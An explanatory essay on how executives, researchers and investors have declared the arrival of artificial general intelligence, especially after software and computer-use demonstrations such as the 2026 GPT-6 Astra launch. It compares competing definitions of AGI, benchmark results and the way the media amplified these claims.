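# Declarations of artificial general intelligence after software-engineering demonstrations, and their effect on expectations

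## What AGI means, and the ways of saying it has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with roughly human breadth of ability, unlike a program that only plays chess. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the phrase to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists from 2001. For a long time people forecast AGI's arrival, but since 2023 researchers, executives and investors have repeatedly said that it already exists, often after watching a system write software or operate a computer unusually well.

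In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and singled out Astra's skill at operating a user's computer, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, offered to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The three men may well agree about everything Astra did. They may mean different things by AGI, and they were also making different kinds of statement.

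### Models, agents, benchmarks and harnesses

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing. The science journalist George Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that good prediction requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. A coding agent is a language model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, over many steps and with little human direction.

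A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. People arguing about AGI constantly cite ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to explore an unfamiliar environment without instructions and work out the goal. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 97% or higher. On the same list, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5% on the first ARC test and 2.55% on the third, so a high score on one test may not predict a high score on another.

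The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The model itself only produces text, and the harness runs the code. The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's results. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by a research society for the field, reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

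### Four definitions

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, were defining intelligence in general, for any machine or animal, and not AGI. Intelligence, on their account, is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is a game of turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent answers with an action, and so on without end. The agent's score in one environment is the total reward it can expect:

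V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

An agent's score in any environment cannot exceed 1 because Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards total at most 1. An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its scores over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Nobody can compute this sum exactly, only approximate it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build.

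Learning is central to this view. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a turn with another that explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 a turn. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 turns but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000, so which is better depends on how long one is prepared to wait. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to adapt and learn as fast as the problem allows, and they attribute handling a hard problem straight away to experience.

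OpenAI picked an economic yardstick. In its Charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported that April, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Learning doesn't come into it. Morris and colleagues like the fact that economic value is something one can measure, but they object that some tasks take intelligence and have no clear price, and that a system has to be in use before it produces any value at all. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and whatever a society chooses to reward. The company has also used a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", in OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*. (Which humans, Johnson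 asks, and smarter at what?)

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid that rates systems by breadth and performance. A system is either narrow or general, and a general system covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Emerging" performance is equal to or somewhat better than that of an unskilled person. The higher levels compare the system only with adults who have the relevant skill: "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. To earn a general rating, a system must reach that level on most tasks. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals Emerging AGI and placed no system at a higher general level.

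The grid also shows how widely definitions of AGI differ, from its first level to its fourth. Morris and colleagues put OpenAI's Charter at about Exceptional and Legg's later definition at Competent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that existing language models already were AGI, which puts their definition at Emerging. The grid's designers deliberately proposed no test to go with it, and the follow-up from Google DeepMind, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), begins with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

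*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a numerical score for AGI. Its more than thirty authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the field's most persistent critics. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. It bases the score on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each of ten domains counts for 10% of the score, and an AI must reach 100% to qualify as AGI.

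| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

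Hendrycks and colleagues left programming off the list because they wanted to measure cognitive abilities rather than specialised, economically valuable know-how, so a model gains nothing directly from being a superb programmer. They admit that weighting the abilities equally is one choice among many, and since people grade the tasks by hand, two graders could arrive at different totals. In August 2026 the scorecard's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), from November, still uses the original table. The 57% total is therefore too old to describe the systems of late 2026.

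### One imagined system

Is a system AGI if it writes software as well as the best human programmers and handles most other office tasks tolerably, but retains nothing from one day to the next? If an insurer used it to handle claims, someone would have to explain the firm's rules to it every day, and after a month it would be no better at the job than on the first morning.

| Definition | Place of learning | Verdict |
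|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Close to the heart of intelligence | A degree, with no line to cross; poor wherever reward takes weeks of learning |
| OpenAI (Charter) | None | Not for software alone; yes, if its software can do most paid work better than people |
| Morris and colleagues | A prerequisite for generality | Exceptional narrow AI at programming; Emerging AGI at most overall |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | One domain in ten | Not AGI, though the score could reach 90% |

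OpenAI's Charter gives the people who declare AGI after a software demonstration their best case. A system that can write a good claims-handling program does not need to learn claims handling. If enough of the economy's work could be automated this way, the system would meet the Charter's standard without having learned a job. Whether that could happen is a question about work, and analysing the word "intelligence" will not answer it.

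The grid is a little more flexible than the table suggests. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality, but they leave open which tasks, if any, a system must always pass at a given level.

Hendrycks and colleagues considered almost exactly this case. They write that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would suffer from a form of "amnesia", so they want evaluators to publish the whole profile along with the total. They also describe how engineers hide the gap by loading an entire codebase into the model's working memory at the start of each session, which makes the model seem familiar with the project. In their view, this breaks down on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. A defender could answer that a harness that keeps good notes is a memory in every respect an employer cares about. The insurer's system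 is assumed to fail even with its notes, but real systems have to be checked.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would presumably call it AGI, since it can do far more than anyone directly trained it to do. All these people could agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about how much it matters that it cannot learn.

### What a declaration commits its speaker to

The most demanding way to say that AGI has arrived is as a formal finding. Somebody has to fix a definition, a test and a pass mark before the system is tested, and whoever announces the result has to accept it either way. AGI Society reviewed decades of proposals and concluded that no empirical test is generally accepted. Two parties can still agree on a private test, as OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly did with a figure of $100 billion in profit. ARC Prize, which tested Astra independently, said explicitly that it was not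 claiming the model is AGI. Morris and colleagues point out that it is easier to show that a system falls short of a level than to show that it qualifies. Showing that it falls short takes only some tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, as in Walsh's example of the eight-year-old. To qualify, it has to pass the great majority of a broad benchmark, including new tasks that the testers keep adding.

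Brockman committed himself to much less when he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A statement of personal belief requires the speaker to be sincere and to have some reasons. He doesn't have to say what observation would change his mind, and nobody else has to agree. Huang's "AGI has arrived" is phrased as a finding, but neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, so it is better to treat both remarks as the beliefs of executives whose companies are partners.

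Some speakers use their own definition of AGI. They must then call every other system that meets it AGI too, and their announcement gives people who define the term differently no reason to think AGI has arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies a definition that the consultancy had published 13 months earlier, well before Astra existed, so Forrester can't have fitted the definition to the model. The paper also grants that current models do not adapt to a user's preferences over months, which makes its AGI similar to the insurer's forgetful programmer.

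A scholarly argument exposes its author to more criticism, because other people can attack its premises one at a time and the author owes them an answer or a retraction. Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI is already here, partly because models pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge cannot tell them from a person in conversation. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, argues that such claims redefine AGI. It adds that a program named Eugene Goostman had reportedly passed the test by exploiting conversational cues and gullible judges, which seriously weakens the Turing test premise. It also argues that identical behaviour can come from quite different processes, since pigeons can learn to pick out photographs of people without any general grasp of what they are doing. This objection seems less decisive,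 because the paper relies on Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of intelligence, and their measure considers only behaviour and leaves the agent's inner workings open. Marcus and his co-authors could reply that testing the pigeon in a wide enough range of environments would reveal that it lacks this general grasp.

People also say that AGI has arrived in rumours and jokes. Someone who is joking isn't committed to the claim, and someone who passes on a rumour vouches only for having heard it. Both matter because people who read or hear "AGI is here" third-hand often can't tell whether it started as a joke, a rumour or a serious claim.

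### Forecasts, superintelligence and the singularity

These are all declarations about the present. The writer Benjamin Todd reports a forecast in *Do we already have AGI?*: Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said early in 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years". Unlike a forecast, a declaration can be checked now and can be premature. Brockman combined the two when he said that in a couple of years, people looking back will probably date the creation of AGI to about this time. His prediction is about other people's judgment, so it could fail even if he was right about Astra.

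Others doubt that AGI will have a single arrival date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time" (quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that there is no clear finish line because different capabilities arrive at different times, and they call the term AGI not very useful. Seven months later, Hendrycks co-authored a scorecard that put the finish line at 100%.

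Superintelligence refers to a level of performance. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. For Morris and colleagues, it is the top general cell of the grid, where a system outperforms every human across a wide range of tasks. Level is distinct from breadth, and a system can have one without the other. Musser's examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. People still conflate AGI with superintelligence, and OpenAI's Charter adds to the confusion by setting its bar for AGI only one level below the top.

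The singularity is an event rather than a kind of system, and usually means the point at which machines improve their own successors so quickly that people can no longer follow or predict the results. The closest of Hendrycks and colleagues' definitions is "recursive AI", a system that carries out all AI research and development without human input and so produces markedly better systems. They allow that such a system could arrive before or after AGI.

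## How declarations have been made and received

Researchers claimed to have built thinking machines before the term AGI existed. In a 1958 article for operations researchers, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create." Their program Logic Theorist had already found proofs for theorems in a standard work of mathematical logic. They also forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which did not happen until 1997. It is harder to say whether their declaration was wrong, because that depends on whether finding proofs counts as thinking. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, their best-known critic, reported in 1965 that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten one of the early chess programs, and two years later he lost to a newer program himself.

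### From "sparks" to "already here"

The modern run of declarations began with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Sébastien Bubeck and thirteen colleagues at Microsoft Research had spent months with an early version, and they wrote in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that it "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Much of their evidence was software that GPT-4 had written. It produced a working three-dimensional game from a few lines of plain English, and it drew a crude but recognisable unicorn in a language meant for technical diagrams.

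Bubeck and colleagues took their definition of intelligence from a joint statement signed by a group of psychologists in 1994. The definition includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. They reported that GPT-4 planned badly and could not learn from experience, so calling it an "incomplete" AGI was honest and a fairly large concession.

Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, which affected how the paper was received. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, complained to the New York Times that big companies were using the research paper format for publicity. He could point to the paper itself, in which Bubeck and colleagues admit that their approach is subjective and informal. Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiments because the version OpenAI released was not the one the team had tested.

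Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig dropped the qualification seven months later. Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google and Norvig had directed its research, so they too had ties to the industry they were praising. In their essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in the magazine Noema, they wrote of ChatGPT and its rivals that "decades from now, they will be recognized as the first true examples of AGI". They called the models general because they could discuss almost any topic in many languages and follow instructions for tasks that nobody had specifically trained them to do. They argued that the models' flaws didn't count against this, just as historians call the ENIAC of 1945 a general-purpose computer although it was slow and kept breaking down.

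The ENIAC comparison illustrates that a machine can be general long before it is any good. But the ENIAC has a stronger claim to generality than language models do. Mathematicians can prove that a computer of its kind will run any program, given enough time and memory. Nobody has a proof like that for a language model, so people have to check its breadth one task at a time. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig attribute other people's reluctance to call these models AGI partly to a belief in human uniqueness and to worry about the economic consequences. A simpler reason is that many people meant something more demanding by AGI.

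In December 2024 Vahid Kazemi, an OpenAI engineer, posted on X that in his opinion "we have already achieved AGI", and that the company's new model o1 made this even clearer. Unlike most people who have made such declarations, he included his definition in the same message. He wrote that the models were not better than any human at any task, but were "better than most humans at most tasks". This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because most people have never read an X-ray or written a line of code. A system could therefore beat most people at radiology and programming while being a poor radiologist and a mediocre programmer. Press coverage focused on Kazemi's employer and on how much easier his definition was to meet than the one in OpenAI's Charter.

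Motive is much less of an issue with Tyler Cowen, an economist who works for no AI company. On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released its o3 model, he wrote on the blog Marginal Revolution: "I think it is AGI, seriously." He told readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks and said that, as with pornography, he knew AGI when he saw it. An earlier post on the same blog, excerpted in M.G. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, expressed doubt that the concept was well defined and raised the question of whether such a system could dribble a basketball "with smarts".

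Cowen's test measures the gap between a system and what its user had expected. Two people using the same model can therefore get opposite results, and someone who had expected very little would have found AGI years earlier. The test also covers only the questions the user thinks to ask. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, responded to Cowen within days by trying an altered riddle. In the original, a surgeon refuses to operate on an injured boy because the boy is the surgeon's son, though his father is elsewhere. The solution is that the surgeon is his mother. Mollick removed the puzzle by having the surgeon say "I can operate on this boy", but o3 still answered that the surgeon was the mother. He suggested the term "jagged AGI" for a system that is superhuman at some tasks but fails at closely related ones.

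### The argument in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California, San Diego, published the fullest argument for a declaration in *Nature* in February 2026. None of them was announcing a product. They argue that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth of ability, but not perfection, mastery of every field or a mind built like a human one. No single person is perfect or masters every field, and a different kind of mind might still be intelligent. People judge each other's intelligence from what they say and do, and Chen and colleagues think the same evidence should count for a machine. Language models now hold conversations that pass for human, do well in examinations across many subjects and help with research mathematics. On this view, anyone who refuses to call the models generally intelligent should explain what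 a person has shown that they haven't.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus deny that behaviour alone can establish whether a system has general intelligence. Among other examples, they cite a 2025 comparison by Loru and colleagues, in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The people and the models often gave the same final rating, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement. The models gave confident ratings even when the uncertainty was stated in the input.

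This is better evidence than the pigeons because overconfidence is a kind of behaviour, so a broad enough behavioural test would detect it. The three critics may not welcome that reason, since Chen and colleagues could fully accept the finding and ask how much it should count against a system that does so much else. The same is true of the critics' medical example, which cites tests in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, then became unstable when the cases changed slightly. A doctor who gets the diagnosis right without seeing the scan is obviously relying on something else. That is a good reason to distrust the score, but it leaves open whether better-designed behavioural tests could be trusted.

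Their economic evidence is weaker. They quote the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Earlier in the piece, they complain about people who redefine AGI in economic terms. They can fairly answer that general intelligence should have economic effects even if those effects don't define it. But the estimate depends on how quickly firms adopt AI and on what Acemoglu expected the models to be able to do. It could turn out right even if the models were already generally intelligent, because companies might be slow to use them.

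The two sides also define AGI differently. Marcus and his co-authors hold that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions. Chen and colleagues require about as much breadth and depth as people have. Today's models could have the breadth but lack the robustness, in which case each side would be right by its own definition.

### A billion-dollar app

Jensen Huang first declared AGI on Lex Fridman's podcast, in an episode that Noqta's *Jensen Huang Declares 'We Have Achieved AGI,' Sparking Fierce Industry Debate* (2026) dates to 23 March. Fridman supplied the definition by asking how long it would take an AI to innovate, find customers and manage a team well enough to build a billion-dollar company. Huang answered that AGI had already been achieved, but he relaxed the test as he spoke. R&D World reports that his example was an agent that creates a briefly viral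 app worth a billion dollars, which then "kind of dies away". He said of a company like his own, "The odds of 100,000 of those agents building Nvidia is 0%."

Being unable to build Nvidia doesn't by itself disqualify an AI as AGI, since almost no human could build Nvidia. The concession weakens the claim about managing a team more, because good management shows in a company that lasts, while a viral app may owe far more to luck. If a million agents each released an app, one might well make a fortune even if none of them had sound judgment.

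Huang's declaration spread much more widely than the definition behind it. Fortune's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) did note in its headline that no one can agree on what the term means. R&D World contrasted Huang with Marcus, who calls language models "deeply flawed imitators", but Marcus said this in a Royal Society speech in October 2025, five months before Huang spoke. Marcus was arguing about whether the models are intelligent, while Huang was talking about whether one could make a lot of money.

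Two investors declared AGI in the same year. Sequoia Capital, a venture firm, published an essay that based its claim on coding agents. Marc Andreessen, whose own firm also invests in AI, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AGI had arrived about three months earlier. TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* reports that he credited several companies and named GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 as being "as smart as a person". His evidence was that 99% of the time, the answers he gets are better than those he would get from almost any expert he has access to. That is impressive if true, since he can presumably reach some very good experts. But he chose the questions and judged the answers himself, so his experience is little evidence of whether the system could do an expert's job for a month.

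By the summer, some of the same executives were making a larger claim. Elon Musk and Sam Altman each said that the singularity had arrived or was under way, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, and Marcus replied that "none of them has actually defined what they mean". Huang dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up", not long before he declared AGI again.

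### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a press briefing and a promotional video. The video opened with a 1980s demonstration in which a person asks a computer to draw a yellow circle, and it does. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI employees next talked to Astra, which turned a yellow circle into a rocket ship and then into a full 3D game within minutes. They also had it create an eBay listing by voice alone. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* describes another demonstration, in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court. OpenAI's other examples included a circuit board layout, an animated car transmission and a draft tax return prepared from a wage statement.

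Microsoft's 2023 demonstrations of GPT-4 also included a 3D game, but the model only wrote the code, and a person ran it. Astra operates the computer itself, through the same screens and buttons that people use, and can work on other tasks at the same time. Brockman had reason to emphasize this difference. He told Stratechery, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, that developers had spent two years writing a separate connector for each piece of software, and that a model able to use any program as a person does would be "almost this universal connector".

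OpenAI chose all of these tasks, however, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, called the interaction in the video "seamless, albeit staged". OpenAI's own measurements were more mixed. On part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* also reports scores of 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating whole workflows. These are probably the most relevant figures of the launch, because OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks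 of economic work was absent.

### What Brockman said

Brockman's statements about AGI at the briefing varied considerably in strength. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". He said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun, and he thought it reasonable to call Astra the first AGI. He also said that people looking back would date AGI to about this time, and that "I think it might be about this model." When a reporter then asked him directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI, he said he personally thought they were there, according to ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*. He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified.

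Another question was whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Siegler, citing the technology site The New Stack, reports the answer that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, a Swiss report, describes the answer as dodging the question and remarks that nobody can refute AGI as long as it is a feeling.

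"I think we're there" is a plain statement of belief, and neither hedge weakens it. "Might" applies to which model people will eventually pick, and "not unreasonable to feel" to whether a feeling is permissible. Three days later he wrote on X that the AGI era was now beginning, whether people credited "this model, the last one, or the next one". ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026) reproduces the post in English. If the first AGI is the next model, then AGI doesn't exist yet, so the era, as he describes it there, can begin before AGI does.

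Brockman could have made a better case. In the spring he had told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" and that he expected AGI within a couple of years. By AGI he meant, roughly, an AI that would still be jagged but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, also quotes him as saying of text models that the debate was settled and "it is going to go to AGI". So Brockman had stated a standard months before the launch, and central to it was operating a computer, the skill he stressed in September. He told Stratechery that computer use had "really crossed the threshold for me". If he had repeated the standard at the briefing, reporters could have compared Astra with it and might have asked whether 72.6% was high enough to count as "almost any" task.

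The Stratechery interviewer offered Brockman a different definition, under which AGI would be a model that keeps learning. Brockman replied that the system must be able to learn from its user and adapt. He considered it a detail whether it does so by changing the model or by writing notes on a scratchpad. An admirer of the insurer's forgetful claims handler would need this defence, which works only if the notes are good enough.

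### How the briefing became headlines

Siegler predicted on the day that "every headline" would be the closing line. Many headlines did use it, but often attributed it to OpenAI instead of Brockman. Axios reported in its article that Brockman "personally believes" OpenAI has reached AGI, but its headline attributed "Welcome to the AGI era" to OpenAI. Gizmodo also credited the company. According to Business Standard, OpenAI had made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces "a new generation of intelligence" and the world's most intelligent and best aligned model, which is a bold claim but not a claim of AGI. The mistake is understandable, since Brockman was speaking as president at the company's own event, but it presents his personal opinion as the organisation's finding.

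The claim also grew stronger as people repeated it. Under its headline, Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* attributes to OpenAI the claim that Astra "marks the arrival" of AGI, but a few sentences later it quotes Brockman's "might". InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Russian report, quotes Brockman as saying that the release of Astra marks the transition to the age of AGI. None of the English accounts includes this statement, so it is probably a paraphrase that was put in quotation marks during translation. The editors at ynet kept the doubt, writing in their headline that AGI may already have been reached.

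Reporters are only partly to blame. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) took the quote "I think we're there" from the Washington Post, and its headline summarizes those words fairly. Brockman had given both a cautious version of the claim and a shorter, bolder one.

Brockman didn't define AGI in either statement, so journalists supplied their own definitions. Franzen used the one in OpenAI's Charter, and The Next Web used the looser "generally smarter than humans". Forlini wrote that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system able to do *all* economically valuable work at least as well as people, which is stricter than the Charter's "most". Readers of the three articles would have formed different ideas of what Brockman believed had happened. Outlets also reported different scores on ARC-AGI-3. Franzen gave 98.6% where others gave 99.9%,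 and Forlini gave 66% for the standard harness where Business Standard gave 62.7%.

### Huang's endorsement and Altman's doubts

Huang joined in on 6 September with a post on X of about thirty words. He wrote "AGI has arrived", congratulated OpenAI, mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips used to train Astra, and promised "400K GPUs coming online next". (The syndicated copy in The Tribune, *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, gives the number of chips used to train Astra as a sum in rupees.) TechSpot objected in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, that he was promoting his own company's product. TechRadar read the post the same way in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’*.

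Huang's interest in selling chips doesn't make him wrong about what they produced. The bigger problem is that he had already declared AGI in March. Under the definition he used then, AGI had arrived before Astra and there was nothing new to announce. He didn't say whether he had since adopted a stricter one. Investors seem to have taken the news calmly, and Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, tried to explain why the market didn't care. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that on the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

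Altman's position is the hardest to determine. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". In the summer of 2026, according to 龙's article *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* on a Chinese financial site, he said on a podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was already near the threshold. Days before the Astra launch, he told another podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term". Hindustan Times noted the tension between these remarks and Brockman's welcome to the AGI era.

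The two remarks are compatible, since someone can think a word is too vague to be useful and also think the latest model satisfies any sensible reading of it. But Altman can't rely on both thoughts at once, because if the term is too poorly defined to matter, "near the threshold" gave his listeners very little information. In Siegler's harsher reading, Brockman was calling AGI what it had become, "a marketing term", and saw no downside in using it for marketing.

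### Replies to a different definition

Five people who commented on Astra in the days around its launch had five different standards in mind.

| Person | Standard | View of Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer, as he said in the spring | "We're there", in his personal opinion |
| Huang | None given in September; in March, an agent that could briefly build a billion-dollar business | AGI has arrived |
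| Toby Walsh | All human cognitive capabilities | Would be "amazed" if it matched them |
| Rebecca Johnson | No definition is stable enough to use | Does not believe it is AGI |
| Marcus | Ten tasks from a bet | Perhaps one or two achieved |

Walsh's offer to eat his hat is a good challenge to anyone who thinks Astra can do everything a person can, but Brockman doesn't seem to think that. In the spring he had said that OpenAI's models still struggled with "very basic tasks" a human can do, and that AGI would be jagged when it came. He could therefore watch Astra fail in front of Walsh's eight-year-old and keep his opinion. Walsh would answer that this isn't what "AGI" means, and ordinary usage supports him, but that is a disagreement about the definition. He made a stronger point about the evidence to Information Age. Brockman had boasted about ARC-AGI-3, and Walsh noted that it measures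 how efficiently a system adapts to new problems and leaves out many other parts of intelligence.

Johnson objected to the definitions themselves. She said the Charter puts economic productivity above things like care, ethical judgment and democratic reasoning, an objection that would stand even if Astra met the Charter's standard. She also told Information Age that she doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, "because there is no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" to judge it by. Her reason supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that Brockman and Huang haven't justified their claim. If nobody can say what would count as AGI, nobody can say that Astra falls short of it either.

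Marcus answered Huang within hours. In a passage that Forrester quotes, he wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Huang's post was thirty words long, and this description of it is hard to fault. Marcus then applied his own standard, a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI will manage at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that Marcus thought Astra might satisfy one or two.

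Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped to write the definition based on a well-educated adult and Forrester thinks several of the ten tasks are closer to superintelligence. The accusation has some merit, since the list includes Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, which hardly any well-educated adults produce. Forrester isn't neutral either, because it uses a lower standard that allows it to announce that AGI is here. Marcus can also say that he and his opponent, Brundage, agreed on the list, a target number and a deadline well before Astra existed, which nobody at the launch had done. But Huang and Brockman never signed up to that agreement, so it binds only Marcus and Brundage.

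## What software demonstrations show and what they leave out

In 1981 a small British company, D.J. "AI" Systems, began selling a program called The Last One. The user described a new program by choosing from menus, and The Last One wrote it in BASIC, the language most home computers ran. The name was a boast that nobody would have to write another program. It produced working software, but users still had to work out, step by step, what they wanted the computer to do, and doing that reliably takes most of the skill a programmer needs.

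Four years later the computer scientist David Parnas remarked, in an essay on missile defence software, that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers then had. That describes The Last One well. It also raises the question of how much of a modern coding agent's finished program people had already supplied in another form, such as a specification, a set of tests or an older program to copy.

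### Demonstrations, tests and ordinary use

In a demonstration, the presenters choose the task and decide which results to show. In a test, somebody else sets the tasks and fixes the scoring rule in advance. In ordinary use, people give the software work they needed done anyway, and the results affect them. OpenAI gave a demonstration when it showed Astra booking a tennis court. Astra's 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0 was a test result, although OpenAI measured it.

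A demonstration can prove that a system is able to do something, but it is poor evidence of how often it succeeds. Suppose an agent completes a certain job once in seven tries. The chance that it fails 15 times in a row is (6/7)¹⁵, or about 10%, so a company that makes 15 attempts has about a 90% chance of filming at least one success. An agent that succeeded every time would produce the same video. The number of attempts is therefore one of the most useful facts about a demonstration, but companies seldom publish it.

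Large programs are harder to produce by retrying until one attempt succeeds by luck, and nobody gets a working compiler that way. If the makers publish the code, anyone can run it, but outsiders usually have to take the makers' word for how many runs failed and how much of the design came from a person.

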